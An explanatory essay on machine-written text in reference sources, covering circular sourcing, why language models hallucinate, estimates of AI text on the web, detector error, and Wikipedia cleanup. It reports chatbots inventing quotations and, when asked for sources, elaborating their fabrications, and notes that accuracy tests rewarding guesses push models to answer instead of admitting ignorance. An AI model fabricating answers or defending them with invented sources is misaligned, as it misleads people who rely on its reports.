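# AI-Generated Text in the Reference Sources Used to Check Facts

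## What a reference source is and what makes a check independent

A reference source is any text or database that people or machines consult to decide whether a claim is true, such as an encyclopedia, a government website, a scientific paper or a set of search results. In the Reuters Institute's *How public checks information it thinks might be wrong*, survey respondents named official sources, such as government websites, more widely than news media as places to check doubtful claims on digital platforms. On search engines, they also named fact-checkers, Wikipedia and specialist sites nearly as often as news outlets. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, a growing share of reference material has been machine-written, meaning that a language model generated or substantially rewrote it.

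Many of the claims people want to check now also come from language models. According to the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026), 10% of respondents to the Digital News Report for 2026 had used an AI chatbot for news in the past week. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* reports that 44% of the chatbot users who click through to a source do so to verify facts. Whether clicking through helps them verify a fact depends on the source they reach.

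### A museum's founding date, looked up twice

In an invented example, a reader asks a chatbot when a small town's museum opened, and the chatbot answers 1897. The true year is 1911. The reader doubts the answer and decides to look it up.

Suppose the reader goes to the county archive and asks for the town council's minute book. An entry from 1911, in the clerk's handwriting, records the opening, so the reader drops 1897. The clerk may have been careless too, but the cause would have no connection with whatever led the chatbot to 1897. The minute book is therefore an independent check, which means that its chance of being wrong does not depend on the error it is there to catch. It also serves here as the ground truth, which means the facts, or the best record of them, against which people judge a claim. People have to rely on a record here because nobody can go back to the opening day.

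Suppose the reader types the question into a search engine instead and finds a page about local attractions that gives the date as 1897. The page's owner had asked the same chatbot the same question months earlier and pasted in the reply. The reader sees two sources agree and becomes more confident in a false date. This is circular sourcing, in which a source appears to confirm a claim but took it, directly or indirectly, from the source the reader is checking.

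The provenance of the attractions page would reveal this, though its wording does not. Provenance is the record of where a text came from, who or what wrote it, and when. The Society of American Archivists includes custody and ownership in its definition, since archivists want to know who has held a document as well as who made it. The minute book has a named clerk, a date and a place on a shelf, while the attractions page may have only a publication date.

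A record from 1911 cannot have copied a chatbot, so it is an independent check on errors that the chatbot introduced. But the chatbot may have copied the record, and the record is not a check on errors that the chatbot inherited from it. If a clerk wrote the wrong year in a minute book, and a scan of the book was in the chatbot's training text, the chatbot and the book will agree on the wrong year.

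In *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine*, the historian Sand (2026) describes a wartime school diary that the diarist's family printed privately in 2019 and that is not available online. The diarist spent the Battle of Saipan in the Japanese countryside and wrote about it from newspaper reports. Sand asked three chatbots what her diary said about Saipan. Google's Gemini Pro said she was a typist working on the island and quoted an opening line that comes from an unidentified soldier's diary, widely quoted on the web. ChatGPT invented quotations. DeepSeek correctly replied that it had no widely known record of such a diary. When Sand asked Gemini Pro and ChatGPT for their sources, both added detail to what they had already made up. This was a quick test of one question, and Sand is reluctant to generalise from it. But without the printed book, Sand would have had fluent answers and no text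 to check them against.

The attractions page has a real counterpart too. In 2023, people who asked Google for an African country beginning with K could get a boxed answer above the search results that no such country exists and that Kenya comes closest. The Atlantic's *AI Search Is Turning Into the Problem Everyone Worried About* (2023) traced the text to ChatGPT. Emergent Mind, a website that teaches people about AI and its flaws, published ChatGPT's answer. A user of the forum Hacker News then quoted the website, and Google's software copied the passage from the forum into the answer box. The website's owner, Mazur (2023), repeats this account in *Emergent Mind in The Atlantic*. When other journalists noticed the error earlier, the box cited Emergent Mind itself, so by the time of the article its link was one step further from ChatGPT. Readers of Emergent Mind would at least have seen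 the sentence on a site about AI, but the answer box omitted that context. The error became a joke because most people know that Kenya begins with K, but hardly anyone knows a small museum's founding date well enough to notice a mistake in it.

### How a chatbot comes to give a wrong date

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting a plausible next word or word fragment. It learns to do this from a training corpus, a very large body of existing text. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* notes that the model picks up errors and outdated information from the corpus along with knowledge, and that this knowledge stops at a fixed cutoff date. The basic process does not include looking up verified facts. A model can therefore write a hallucination, a fluent statement that is false or has no basis in any source, in the same tone as a true statement.

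Bad training text explains only some of this. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that prediction of this kind leads to false statements even when the corpus contains no errors. A model can learn spelling and grammar from millions of examples because they follow patterns, but a birthday is arbitrary. If the corpus lacks it, a model that guesses has 364 wrong dates to choose from and one right one. The capitals of countries are just as arbitrary, but they recur so often that models seldom get them wrong.

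Language models have trouble with facts that appear once or never in their training text, as the founding date of a small-town museum might. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues prove that the rate of hallucination after the first stage of training should be at least about as high as the share of facts that appear exactly once. If a fifth of the birthdays in a corpus appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The link between "once" and "never" comes from a statistical method of Alan Turing's, which uses the proportion of items that appear once in a sample to estimate how much the sample has missed. *PhantomBench* (2026) summarises experiments that also found fabrication more likely the rarer a subject is in the training text.

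*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, describes a small test in which the researchers asked a DeepSeek model three times for the birthday of one of them, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave dates in three different months, none in the right season. The disagreement is some comfort, because a reader who asks again and gets a different answer has reason to doubt it.

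Developers train models further after this first stage, partly to reduce such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests undermine this effort, because most give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that always guesses therefore outscores one that sometimes answers "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* rejects the idea that hallucination is inevitable, because models can decline to answer. How often they decline varies widely. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports a test of 57 models on 200 invented species names, in which the instructions allowed "NA" for an unknown species. The best model gave a false answer 0.5% of the time and the worst 92%. Some chatbots would therefore tell the museum's visitor that they do not know.

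Others would run a search. Retrieval is the step in which a search engine or an AI system selects the documents an answer will be based on. A chatbot with retrieval fetches pages, adds passages from them to the question, and uses those passages to write its answer. This brings in facts that are missing from the training corpus or newer than it, and Kalai and colleagues count it among the effective remedies for hallucination. For the museum, retrieval works well if the search finds a transcript of the minute book. If it finds the attractions page instead, the chatbot is likely to answer 1897 again and link to that page as its source.

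### Four properties that are easy to confuse

"Machine-written", "unchecked", "false" and "copied" are separate properties, though discussions of AI-generated text on the web tend to treat them as one complaint. Each can occur without the others, as the museum example shows. Text is unchecked if no person or reliable test verified its claims before it was published, and plenty of unchecked text is true.

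| Property | A text that has this property and none of the others |
|---|---|
| Machine-written | A language model turns the 1911 minute into a paragraph for a leaflet, and the curator checks every line against the minute book. |
| Unchecked | A resident writes the right year from memory in a blog post, and nobody verifies it. |
| False | A local historian checks a guidebook against the minute book, misreads the clerk's handwriting and prints 1912. |
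| Derived from the same origin as the claim | A chatbot gives the right year from the museum's press release; a reporter uses the same release and rings the press office to confirm it. |

The guidebook is wrong, but it would still help a reader who had heard 1897 from a chatbot, because the conflicting dates would prompt the reader to look again. The newspaper article has the right date, and the reporter did the job properly, but the article adds almost nothing to the chatbot's answer because both would have been wrong if the press release had been. A common origin makes sources less useful for catching each other's errors, and the more possible mistakes they share, the less their agreement counts.

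Scholars who edit old texts have long had to judge whether their sources are independent. The Warring States Project's *Seeing History* explains how they sort manuscripts into families, each descended from the copy where a particular error first appeared. Twenty manuscripts that share an error count as descendants of one copy, even if they came from different monasteries. Circular sourcing also predates chatbots. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025) cites cases, documented by 2009, in which news media repeated fabricated information from Wikipedia, and Wikipedia then used their articles as sources for it.

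People can write false text too. The OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026), a summary labelled "AI generated", describes how a BBC journalist published a blog post of invented facts that chatbots soon repeated as true.

An AI-text detector is a program that estimates from wording whether a language model wrote a text, so even a perfect one would settle only the first property in the table. It would flag the curator's leaflet and pass the historian's guidebook. *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026) makes a similar distinction for training data. One set of experiments concerns whether a passage is human-written or generated, and by which model. Another tests whether this information helps to choose passages that produce better models, by comparing it with a rule that scores each passage directly.

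### The route from an answer to the next model

The museum's false date can spread well beyond one web page. The owner of the attractions page puts the chatbot's reply online without checking it. A volunteer improving an encyclopedia article on the town then adds 1897 and cites the attractions page, and a student cites the encyclopedia. The date now has a footnote, which most readers will take as a sign that someone checked it.

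Librarians now regularly see ghost references, which are citations to works that do not exist. Emilia Marcyk, who heads reference services at the Michigan State University Libraries, told WKAR in *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references* (2026) that before ChatGPT she could be fairly certain a cited work existed somewhere, even if it was hard to get. She cannot prove that a work does not exist, so she can only say that she doesn't see it where a real article should be, and checking this takes far longer than fabricating the citation did.

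Search engines then index the attractions page and the encyclopedia article, and chatbots draw on both when somebody asks about the museum. Scholarly text spreads in much the same way. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes how papers, reviews and citations persist after the research that produced them, and can enter searchable collections, retrieval systems and training data. Errors persist this way along with useful machine-assisted work.

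In the last step, developers gather web pages, encyclopedias and papers to train a new model, and the false date goes in with them. Training on the output of earlier models can also make later ones worse more broadly. Researchers call this model collapse, though they differ over how much degradation the term implies. For the museum, the effect would be narrower and harder to notice. The first chatbot was guessing when it answered 1897, and a reader who asked again might well have been told 1904. By the time the next model is trained, 1897 appears on several web pages, while the minute book isn't online unless someone has scanned it. Later training does remove some common misconceptions, but few developers will be looking for this one. A model can learn a repeated date, so a reader who asks the new chatbot three times will probably get 1897 every time.

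## How much of the web is machine-written, and how accurate it is

How often a reader meets a page like the attractions page in the museum example depends partly on how much of the web is machine-written. Published estimates range from about a tenth to about a half. The estimates differ mostly because researchers counted different things. Much of the remaining difference comes from AI-text detectors, whose mistakes only some researchers correct for. According to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), researchers think a definitive count is impossible with today's tools, partly because people and models increasingly write together.

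### New pages, all pages and whole sites

Nobody has a list of every web page, so researchers sample from archives. The Internet Archive saves dated copies of pages. Common Crawl regularly scans the public web and publishes each scan. Developers also train language models on text from these scans.

Machine-written text makes up a much larger share of new pages than of all pages, because much of the web is older than ChatGPT. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, reports that a detector flagged 10% of all the English pages in a July 2026 sample, but over a third of the pages that appeared after ChatGPT's release. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) covers only new material, using the oldest saved copy of each sampled page, month by month for 33 months. By mid-2025,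 the detector used in that study classed about 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted, close to Pew's figure for newer pages.

The marketing agency Graphite, which counts only articles and listicles, estimates that about half of new ones are mostly AI-generated. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* reports that this share reached 35.9% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two years. The share has stayed near half since early 2025.

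Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that 24% of all web pages, across every language, contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

The machine-written share of all pages can rise even while the share of new articles stays flat. For example, an archive might start with 1,000 human-written pages and each year replace the 200 oldest with new ones, half of them machine-written. The machine-written share of new pages would stay at 50%, while the share of the whole archive would rise to 10% after one year and 20% after two.

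*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) counted websites instead of pages. It scored 15 pages from each site to judge whether the site's prose was mostly machine-generated, because a detector's mistakes on single pages matter less when many pages are scored. It classified 20.9% of the sites it dated to January–July 2026 as mostly machine-generated, along with 13.6% of the sites that Bing returned for how-to questions in 2025.

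The studies also differ in how much AI involvement a page needs to be counted. If a curator asks a chatbot to tidy a paragraph's grammar, the text is AI-edited, but its facts may be unchanged. Visokay and colleagues aim to count such pages, while He and Govindan try to exclude them. Whether a page with mixed authorship is counted also depends on the detector. Visokay and colleagues ran two detectors on 258 texts that people had written with language models. Open Pangram, which was trained on labelled examples, flagged 94% of them, while Binoculars, which measures how predictable the wording is to a language model, flagged 34%.

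| Study | Sample | What counts as machine-written | Correction for detector error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolezal and colleagues | English pages in the Internet Archive, August 2022 to May 2025, one per site | AI-generated or AI-assisted | None |
| Graphite, reported by Axios | 55,400 English articles and listicles in Common Crawl, dated January 2020 to March 2026 | Most of the text AI-written or AI-assisted | False alarms only |
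| Bestvater and colleagues | 490,000 English pages in Common Crawl, January 2021 to July 2026 | Significant signs of AI writing or editing | None |
| Visokay and colleagues | 5.1 million pages in all languages in Common Crawl, January 2019 to August 2026 | AI-generated or AI-edited | False alarms and misses |
| He and Govindan | 117,069 sites with English pages in Common Crawl, January 2020 to July 2026 | Most of the site's prose generated | None, but tested on sites of known origin |

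None of these studies counts unchecked text, which would matter more to a reader with a doubtful date, because detectors judge only the wording.

### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

A detector can go wrong in two ways. Its false-positive rate is the share of human-written pages that it wrongly flags. Its sensitivity is the share of machine-written pages that it catches. The pages it flags are therefore a mixture of correct catches and false alarms:

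flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

Solving this for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In Pew's data, the detector flagged 9.35% of .com pages in 2026 and 1.08% in early 2022, before ChatGPT. Almost none of the 2022 pages can have been machine-written, so 1.08% is a reasonable estimate of the false-positive rate. Pew's essay doesn't give the detector's sensitivity, so estimating the true share requires assuming one. If the detector catches 90% of machine-written pages, the true share is (9.35 − 1.08) / (90 − 1.08), or 9.3%, which is almost the same as the flagged share because the false positives and the misses nearly cancel out. If it catches 60%, the true share is 14.0%.

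False alarms do the most damage when machine-written text is rare. He and Govindan give the example of a web in which 5% of sites are mostly machine-written. A detector that catches all of them but wrongly flags 1% of the other sites would be wrong about roughly one in six of the sites it flags. Misses matter more as machine-written text becomes common.

The false-positive rate is the easier of the two to measure, since researchers can run the detector on pages from before 2022, when almost none were machine-written. Visokay and colleagues did this with 30 old snapshots. They had set Open Pangram to flag 1% of human-written English test passages, but it flagged 4.5% of the English-only web pages and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. Page templates seem to trigger these false positives. The researchers also ran Pangram's commercial detector on 20,100 of the old pages.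 It flagged two, neither of which was among the 1,593 that the open version had flagged.

Sensitivity is harder to measure because nobody has a large set of ordinary web pages known to be machine-written. Researchers use test collections instead, and the results depend heavily on which ones they choose. On fully generated English text, Open Pangram's sensitivity was 89.9% across all the collections that Visokay and colleagues used, but 72.5% once they removed texts from a collection the detector had been trained on. On text in other languages it was 36.3%, and more than half of the non-English pages in their sample were in languages that none of the test collections covered. Their estimate of 17.0% for pages without English is therefore less reliable than their estimate of 32.8% for English-only pages.

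Visokay and colleagues also had to decide when a second detector counts as an independent check on the first. Open Pangram and Binoculars both flagged 5,278 old English-language pages, close to the 5,422 expected by chance, so their false alarms were unrelated. On machine-written text they tended to miss the same passages, which pushes the 24% estimate down. The commercial Pangram detector's misses overlapped much more with Open Pangram's, which comes from the same company. The researchers left the commercial detector out of the estimate because including it would have counted the same evidence twice.

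Detector error does not easily explain the whole gap between Visokay and colleagues' study and Pew's. Both used Common Crawl and Open Pangram, yet the first study's corrected estimate for .com pages is 29.5%, while Pew's flagged share is 9.35%. To explain the whole gap, Pew's detector would have to catch only about 29% of machine-written pages. Pew may well have used a stricter setting, which would produce fewer false alarms but miss more machine-written pages. Its detector flagged about 1% of .com pages from before ChatGPT, while Visokay and colleagues' version flagged 5.2% of older English pages. The pages also differ, as Visokay and colleagues excluded those with fewer than 500 characters of text and included other languages. Together, the two studies support a machine-written share of roughly a tenth to a third for English pages in mid-2026, but not a much narrower range.

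Newer models are making detection harder. In September 2026, He and Govindan generated 67 sites with the latest version of a commercial website builder, and their method, which relies on Binoculars, detected none of them. It also missed test sites written by GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Pangram's commercial detector identified all 67, but running it on 100,000 sites would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars. He and Govindan therefore treat their figures as lower bounds. Their estimate for new sites peaked at 25.0% in the first half of 2025 and then dipped, which they suspect is because text from newer models is harder to detect.

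Graphite's plateau may have a similar cause. If its detectors miss more of the newest text, the true share of machine-written articles could still be rising while the measured share stays flat. This is less likely than it would be with Binoculars, because Graphite used three commercial tools, one of them from Pangram. Still, a flat measured share is weak evidence that people have stopped generating more.

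### Where the text is

Official sources, which many people name as places to check a doubtful claim, contain much less machine-written text than commercial sites. The table shows the shares Pew flagged as machine-written alongside the corrected estimates, which cover all languages.

| Domain | Flagged, early 2022 (Bestvater and colleagues) | Flagged, 2026 (Bestvater and colleagues) | Corrected estimate, August 2026 (Visokay and colleagues) |
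|---|---|---|---|
| .com | 1.08% | 9.35% | 29.5% |
| .org | 0.68% | 4.59% | 14.6% |
| .edu | 0.51% | 1.03% | 6.1% |
| .gov | 0.39% | 0.76% | 5.8% |

The studies rank the domains in the same order but report different amounts of AI-generated text. Pew's figure of about 1% for government pages is rough because the detector flagged about five of 669 pages. The corrected estimates for .edu and .gov were 2.1% and 2.5% in early 2024 and have more than doubled since.

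AI text is also more common on sites that rank lower by links. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites into six tiers with PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the sites linking to a site. The top tier has about 900 sites, including those of Harvard, the European Union and the Internet Archive. In August 2026, 11.6% of pages in the top tier contained AI-generated or AI-edited text, compared with 27.5% in the bottom tier. The gap hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for language, page length and type of domain. The two lowest tiers account for almost four-fifths of the overall growth in AI text since December 2021, mainly because it became more common on their pages, not because they had more pages.

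Those two tiers contain small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, such as a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and an Elks Lodge in Florida. Someone checking a tax rule or the population of France can usually find a well-linked source. The founding date of a small museum, if it is online at all, is more likely to be on a site like these. Machine-written text is therefore most common in the part of the web that holds obscure local facts with the fewest other sources.

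Money explains some of this. In a sample of sites from Common Crawl, He and Govindan found a clear financial incentive, such as advertising or a service for sale, behind 79.6% of the mostly machine-written sites and 59.9% of the others. Eighteen of the machine-written sites paid their advertising income into the same account. Together they had over 290,000 posts, and each site credited all of its articles to a single invented author with an AI-generated portrait.

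A reader who judges an article's provenance by the age of the site or the author's name could be wrong. In 1997, CGS.org belonged to a non-profit called the Center for Governmental Studies, but it later hosted generic blog posts on subjects from weather to tattoos. Another site, about employee benefits, kept the same author's name and topics while its posts became shorter and more formulaic. To see how common such changes are, He and Govindan compared older and newer pages on 34,172 sites that had enough dated pages from before and after ChatGPT's release. On 4,774 of them (14.0%), the later pages looked clearly more machine-written. When the researchers shuffled the dates at random, an average of only 334 sites showed the same change.

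### Whether the web has become less accurate

Dolezal and colleagues also tested whether false statements became more common as machine-written text spread. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini model to pick out up to five checkable claims from each site, such as dates and statistics. Fifty people recruited online then checked the claims from five articles each, with a 20% overlap between people so that the researchers could see how often the checkers agreed. The researchers told them to rely on established sources, such as major news and government sites, and to search for at least a minute or two per claim.

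The checkers marked each claim as supported, refuted, lacking enough evidence, or having conflicting evidence. The researchers counted only refuted claims as errors, then compared each month's error rate with how much machine-written text the detector had found among that month's new sites.

The correlation between machine-written text and false statements was −0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1, so false statements tended to fall slightly as machine-written text increased. The p-value was 0.27, meaning that if there were no real relationship, chance would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about 27% of the time. The study therefore found no significant rise in false statements.

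This is useful evidence against the idea that machine-written pages have flooded the web with obvious falsehoods, but much weaker evidence that they are as accurate as other pages, mainly because the sample was small. Fifty people with five articles each could cover at most 250 articles, and The Decoder also put the number of sites at about 250. That averages seven or eight sites and fewer than 40 claims a month over 33 months.

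Suppose, for illustration, that 4% of claims on human-written pages and 8% of claims on machine-written pages are false. If the machine-written share of new material rises from zero to 35%, the overall error rate rises from 4% to 5.4%. The checkers, who test 38 claims a month, would refute an average of about 1.5 a month at the start and about two at the end. The count varies by more than that from month to month by chance alone, so this test would probably not detect that claims on machine-written pages were twice as likely to be false.

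The monthly comparison also does not show whether the errors were on the machine-written pages, because it matches error rates with the amount of machine-written text across the whole month's sample. Language models improved between 2022 and 2025, and other things about the web changed too.

Counting only refuted claims probably misses many of the errors that matter most here. If a checker had looked up the museum's date of 1897, an online search would not have turned up the minute book, and the checker should have concluded that there was not enough evidence. A careless checker might have found a second page with the same date and marked the claim as supported. Kalai and colleagues showed that models are especially prone to invent facts that are rare in their training text. A two-minute search is also least likely to refute claims about such facts.

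Dolezal and colleagues found one change relevant to fact-checking. New sites were more alike in content in months with more machine-written text (correlation 0.47, p = 0.004). The average similarity between two AI-generated or AI-assisted sites was 33% higher than between two other sites, although both averages were low. Links to outside sources, which readers need to trace a claim, did not decline significantly.

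### How 57% of the internet became "AI-generated"

The well-known claim that 57% of the internet is AI-generated is a misreading of *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* by Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024). They studied translation, using web pages that Common Crawl had collected between December 2017 and February 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release.

The researchers collected 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages, including only sentences that also had a translation on the web. Of these, 57.1% existed in three or more languages and the other 42.9% in exactly two. The 57.1% is therefore a share of translated sentences, not of the whole web. Only 9.4% of the English sentences in the underlying crawls had a translation, so the collection excludes most of them.

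The researchers inferred that machine translation was widespread from a drop in quality as the number of languages rose, but they did not establish that a machine had translated each of those sentences. Sentences in eight or more languages scored 6.2 points lower on an automatic measure of translation quality than sentences in only two.

News coverage gradually changed what the 57.1% figure meant. Vice's *A ‘Shocking’ Amount of the Web Is Already AI-Translated Trash, Scientists Determine* correctly describes it in one passage as a share of the collection, but elsewhere applies it to the sentences "on the web" and concludes that most of the internet is translated. Futurism, citing Vice, wrote that 57.1% of all sentences on the internet had been translated into two or more other languages. beSpacific's *Huge Proportion of Internet Is AI-Generated Slime, Researchers Find* reproduces that passage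 under a headline that omits translation. Digital Trends' *57% of the internet may already be AI sludge* states that 57% of content is "either AI-generated or translated using an AI algorithm", and the popular claim leaves out the second half of that phrase.

Anyone who looked up the number could find several outlets that seemed to confirm it, but all of them had taken it from the same paper. The misreading also drew attention away from what Thompson and colleagues had found about languages with little text online. In many of those languages, a large part of the text on the web already appeared to be machine translation, much of it from low-quality English articles probably produced to earn advertising money.

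## Wikipedia and Stack Overflow: how machine text enters volunteer-run references

A Wikipedia editor could have cited several of the news articles that repeated the 57% figure, and the citation would have looked sound. Wikipedia is an encyclopedia that anyone can edit, and Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer one another's questions. Volunteers write both, and other volunteers correct most of the mistakes. This works as long as people can check bad text as fast as it arrives. It also depends on people continuing to contribute in public, and far fewer programmers now do.

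### How Wikipedia normally catches errors

Wikipedia's rules require editors to have a reliable published source that contains the claim, but not to prove that the claim is true. Verifying a sentence therefore means comparing it with the source it cites. If an article says a museum opened in 1911 and cites a newspaper, a second editor can look for the date in the newspaper. This check won't reveal whether the newspaper itself got the date wrong.

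Wikipedia's editors review each other's work. They watch articles they care about, look over new ones, and can undo any edit. Each article's history page stores its earlier versions, with the time of each change and the account that made it. Few other websites let readers trace the origin of a sentence in such detail.

Removing a whole article takes longer. Editors normally discuss the proposed deletion for seven days and try to reach a consensus, according to heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*. Administrators, who are volunteers with extra powers, have general permission to skip that discussion only in the cases listed in Wikipedia's criteria for speedy deletion. These criteria are meant for pages with no practical chance of surviving a discussion.

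Wikipedia's information page on large language models describes an informal social contract under which editors put significant effort into what they add so that others don't have to clean up after them. Before chatbots, someone who submitted several tidy paragraphs with footnotes had probably read something about the subject. Now a person who has read nothing can use a chatbot to produce the same paragraphs in seconds.

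Checking articles has not sped up as much as writing them. If an article has 20 citations and a reviewer needs ten minutes to find and read each source, the review takes more than three hours, even if the article took a minute to generate. Someone who posts ten such articles in an evening leaves over 30 hours of work for other volunteers. During the debate over faster deletion, one article reviewer complained of a non-stop flood of "horrendous drafts".

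### The Brazilian aardvark

In *The New Yorker* in 2014, Eric Randall traced one case of circular sourcing on Wikipedia to a joke by a 17-year-old student, Dylan Breves. On a trip to Brazil, Breves and his brother had mistaken coatis, relatives of the raccoon, for aardvarks. In July 2008, Breves edited Wikipedia's article on the coati to add that people also called it "a Brazilian aardvark". He gave no source, and nobody removed the phrase.

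Over the next few years the nickname appeared in British newspapers and in a book from a university press. Wikipedia's article then gained a footnote citing a 2010 *Telegraph* article for it. An editor who checked the footnote against the *Telegraph* article would have found the nickname there and accepted the claim, although Breves had made it up.

Wikipedia's history page revealed the circular sourcing, because it showed that the nickname was two years older than the newspaper article that supposedly supported it. By then, enough people had used the name that it had arguably become a real nickname, but repetition cannot make a wrong founding date for a museum true.

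The museum's false date could follow the same loop if someone added 1897 to Wikipedia without a source, a travel site published a chatbot's paragraph repeating it, and an editor then cited the site. No reporter would have to repeat the claim. The chatbot also words the date differently each time, so a search for copied text may not find the connection.

Comparing dates is less reliable here too. The chatbot may have invented 1897 before anyone added it to Wikipedia, so the travel page could be older than the Wikipedia sentence and still provide no evidence for it.

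Wikipedia's information page advises against citing works by language models unless a reliable outlet with rigorous oversight published them and verifiably checked their accuracy. Editors have also reassessed whole outlets that began publishing machine-written articles, including several websites owned by the media company Red Ventures, according to Wikipedia's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide*. But editors can apply the rule only if they recognise that a source is machine-written, which is much harder with an anonymous travel site than with an openly automated encyclopedia such as Grokipedia.

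A machine-written Wikipedia edit can introduce an error that appears in no outside article. A chatbot can write that a local museum opened in 1897 and cite the town's real tourism page, which describes the museum but gives no date. The link works and the page is relevant, so the footnote looks fine until somebody checks the page for the year.

### What reviewers found behind the footnotes

*The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) gives an early estimate of machine-written text on the site. The Princeton University researchers ran two AI-text detectors on about 3,000 English articles created in August 2024. They set each detector to flag 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. At that setting, the detectors flagged over 5% of the new English articles and a smaller share of new German, French and Italian articles.

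The true share could be somewhat lower or higher than the 5% flagged. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the correction from the previous section gives about 4% if the detectors miss nothing and about 7% if they catch 60% of machine-written articles. Brooks and colleagues treat their figure as a lower bound. Detectors probably miss a good deal, since all the types tested in *WETBench* (2025) struggled with realistic Wikipedia edits. The flagged articles tended to be of lower quality, and many promoted their subject or took a side on a controversial topic. But the estimate is two years old, and English Wikipedia has since adopted rules on machine-written articles.

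Wiki Education is a non-profit that trains university students and others to edit Wikipedia, and it brings in about 19% of new active editors on the English edition. In January 2026 it published *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, which describes a check of every new article from its programmes since 2022. The Pangram detector flagged 178 of 3,078 articles, or 5.8%, none of them from before ChatGPT's release. About half of the staff then spent a month reviewing the flagged articles.

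Staff expected to find many fake sources but found them in only 7% of the articles. Most of the citations led to real and relevant works. When staff read those works, they found that more than two-thirds of the flagged articles failed verification, meaning that the articles contained claims missing from the sources they cited. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed.

A claim that fails verification may still be true, but Wiki Education's staff could not tell, and neither can readers who follow the footnote. Cleaning up probably took far longer than the original editors had spent writing. Staff moved recent work back to private drafts, cut other articles down to a few lines, and proposed some for deletion. Other Wikipedia editors then cancelled several of the deletion proposals, which is not very surprising, since most of the text the staff removed had looked acceptable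 at a glance.

This is stronger evidence of bad sourcing than a detector score, because people read the sources. It is less useful for judging how much worse chatbots are than beginners, since Wiki Education does not describe a similar review of the unflagged articles, and students also misread and miscite sources on their own. But a student who had read the sources would be unlikely to get nearly every citation wrong, so much of the problem probably comes from the chatbots.

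In the second half of 2025, Wiki Education began checking participants' edits in near real time and emailing those whose text Pangram flagged. The system raised 1,406 alerts, of which 314 concerned live articles. Most of the others came from early exercises and drafts. A few participants triggered an alert by copying a machine-written section from an existing Wikipedia article to improve it, so some of the flagged text came from editors outside the programme.

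Only 5% of participants had an alert on a live article, while Wiki Education had expected roughly 25% based on the earlier trend. Its later post, *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), reports that the flagged share of students' contributions peaked in spring 2025 and then fell to just above 10%. That figure is higher than 5% partly because it includes drafts.

The warnings may well have caused much of this fall, but there was no comparison group of students who weren't warned. Some students may also have learned to disguise machine-written text, and Wiki Education has no good way to measure what Pangram misses. It uses the detector only to decide which text needs a closer look. The text may stay if the participant can show where each claim appears in its source.

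### Translation and the smaller editions

Wikipedia has separate editions in more than 300 languages, and some have very few people to check the text. Automated articles on Wikipedia are older than language models. In 2002, a program turned US census tables into short articles about American towns. This kind of program fills in a template from a table, so most of its errors come from the table or the template.

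According to *Machines in the Margins* (2025), programs generated over half of the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions of Wikipedia. One user generated over a million articles, of disputed quality, in Egyptian Arabic. These figures show that an edition can contain far more articles than its volunteers are likely to have read, though they do not measure hallucination.

Machine translation creates more opportunities for error, particularly in languages that translation software handles badly. Jacob Judah reported in *MIT Technology Review* in 2025 that volunteers on four African-language Wikipedia editions estimated that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. The volunteers know these editions well, but their estimates don't come from a systematic sample. Judah also reported that people who did not speak Greenlandic had written nearly all the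 articles in the Greenlandic edition. Its administrator, Kenneth Wehr, eventually asked for the edition to close.

English Wikipedia has many more reviewers, but machine translation still caused problems there. The Open Knowledge Association, a non-profit, pays translators a monthly stipend and uses language models to automate most of the work. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* reports that a draft about the French La Bourdonnaye family cited a specific page of a book for the family's origins. The Wikipedia editor Ilyas Lebleu checked the page and found no mention of the family.

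Lebleu then checked the first few translations on a list, to avoid relying on hand-picked failures. Some had swapped sources or gained unsourced sentences. An article about the French Senate election of 1879 had gained paragraphs that cited unrelated sources. Because these additions weren't in the original articles, readers couldn't rely on any checking done on the originals.

The association advertised the job at $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week and expected translators to complete 5 to 20 articles a week, depending on length. A translator completing 20 articles in 40 hours would have two hours to translate each one and check its sources. The association's founder, Jonathan Zimmermann, told 404 Media that there is no fixed quota and that translators must check their text against the cited sources. He has since added a second language model that compares each draft with the original,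 alongside human review.

Editors decided to let the association's translators continue, but a translator who receives four valid warnings within six months for text that fails verification will be blocked after one more example. Editors may then delete that translator's work without examining each article, unless an editor in good standing takes responsibility for it.

### From deleting obvious cases to a general ban

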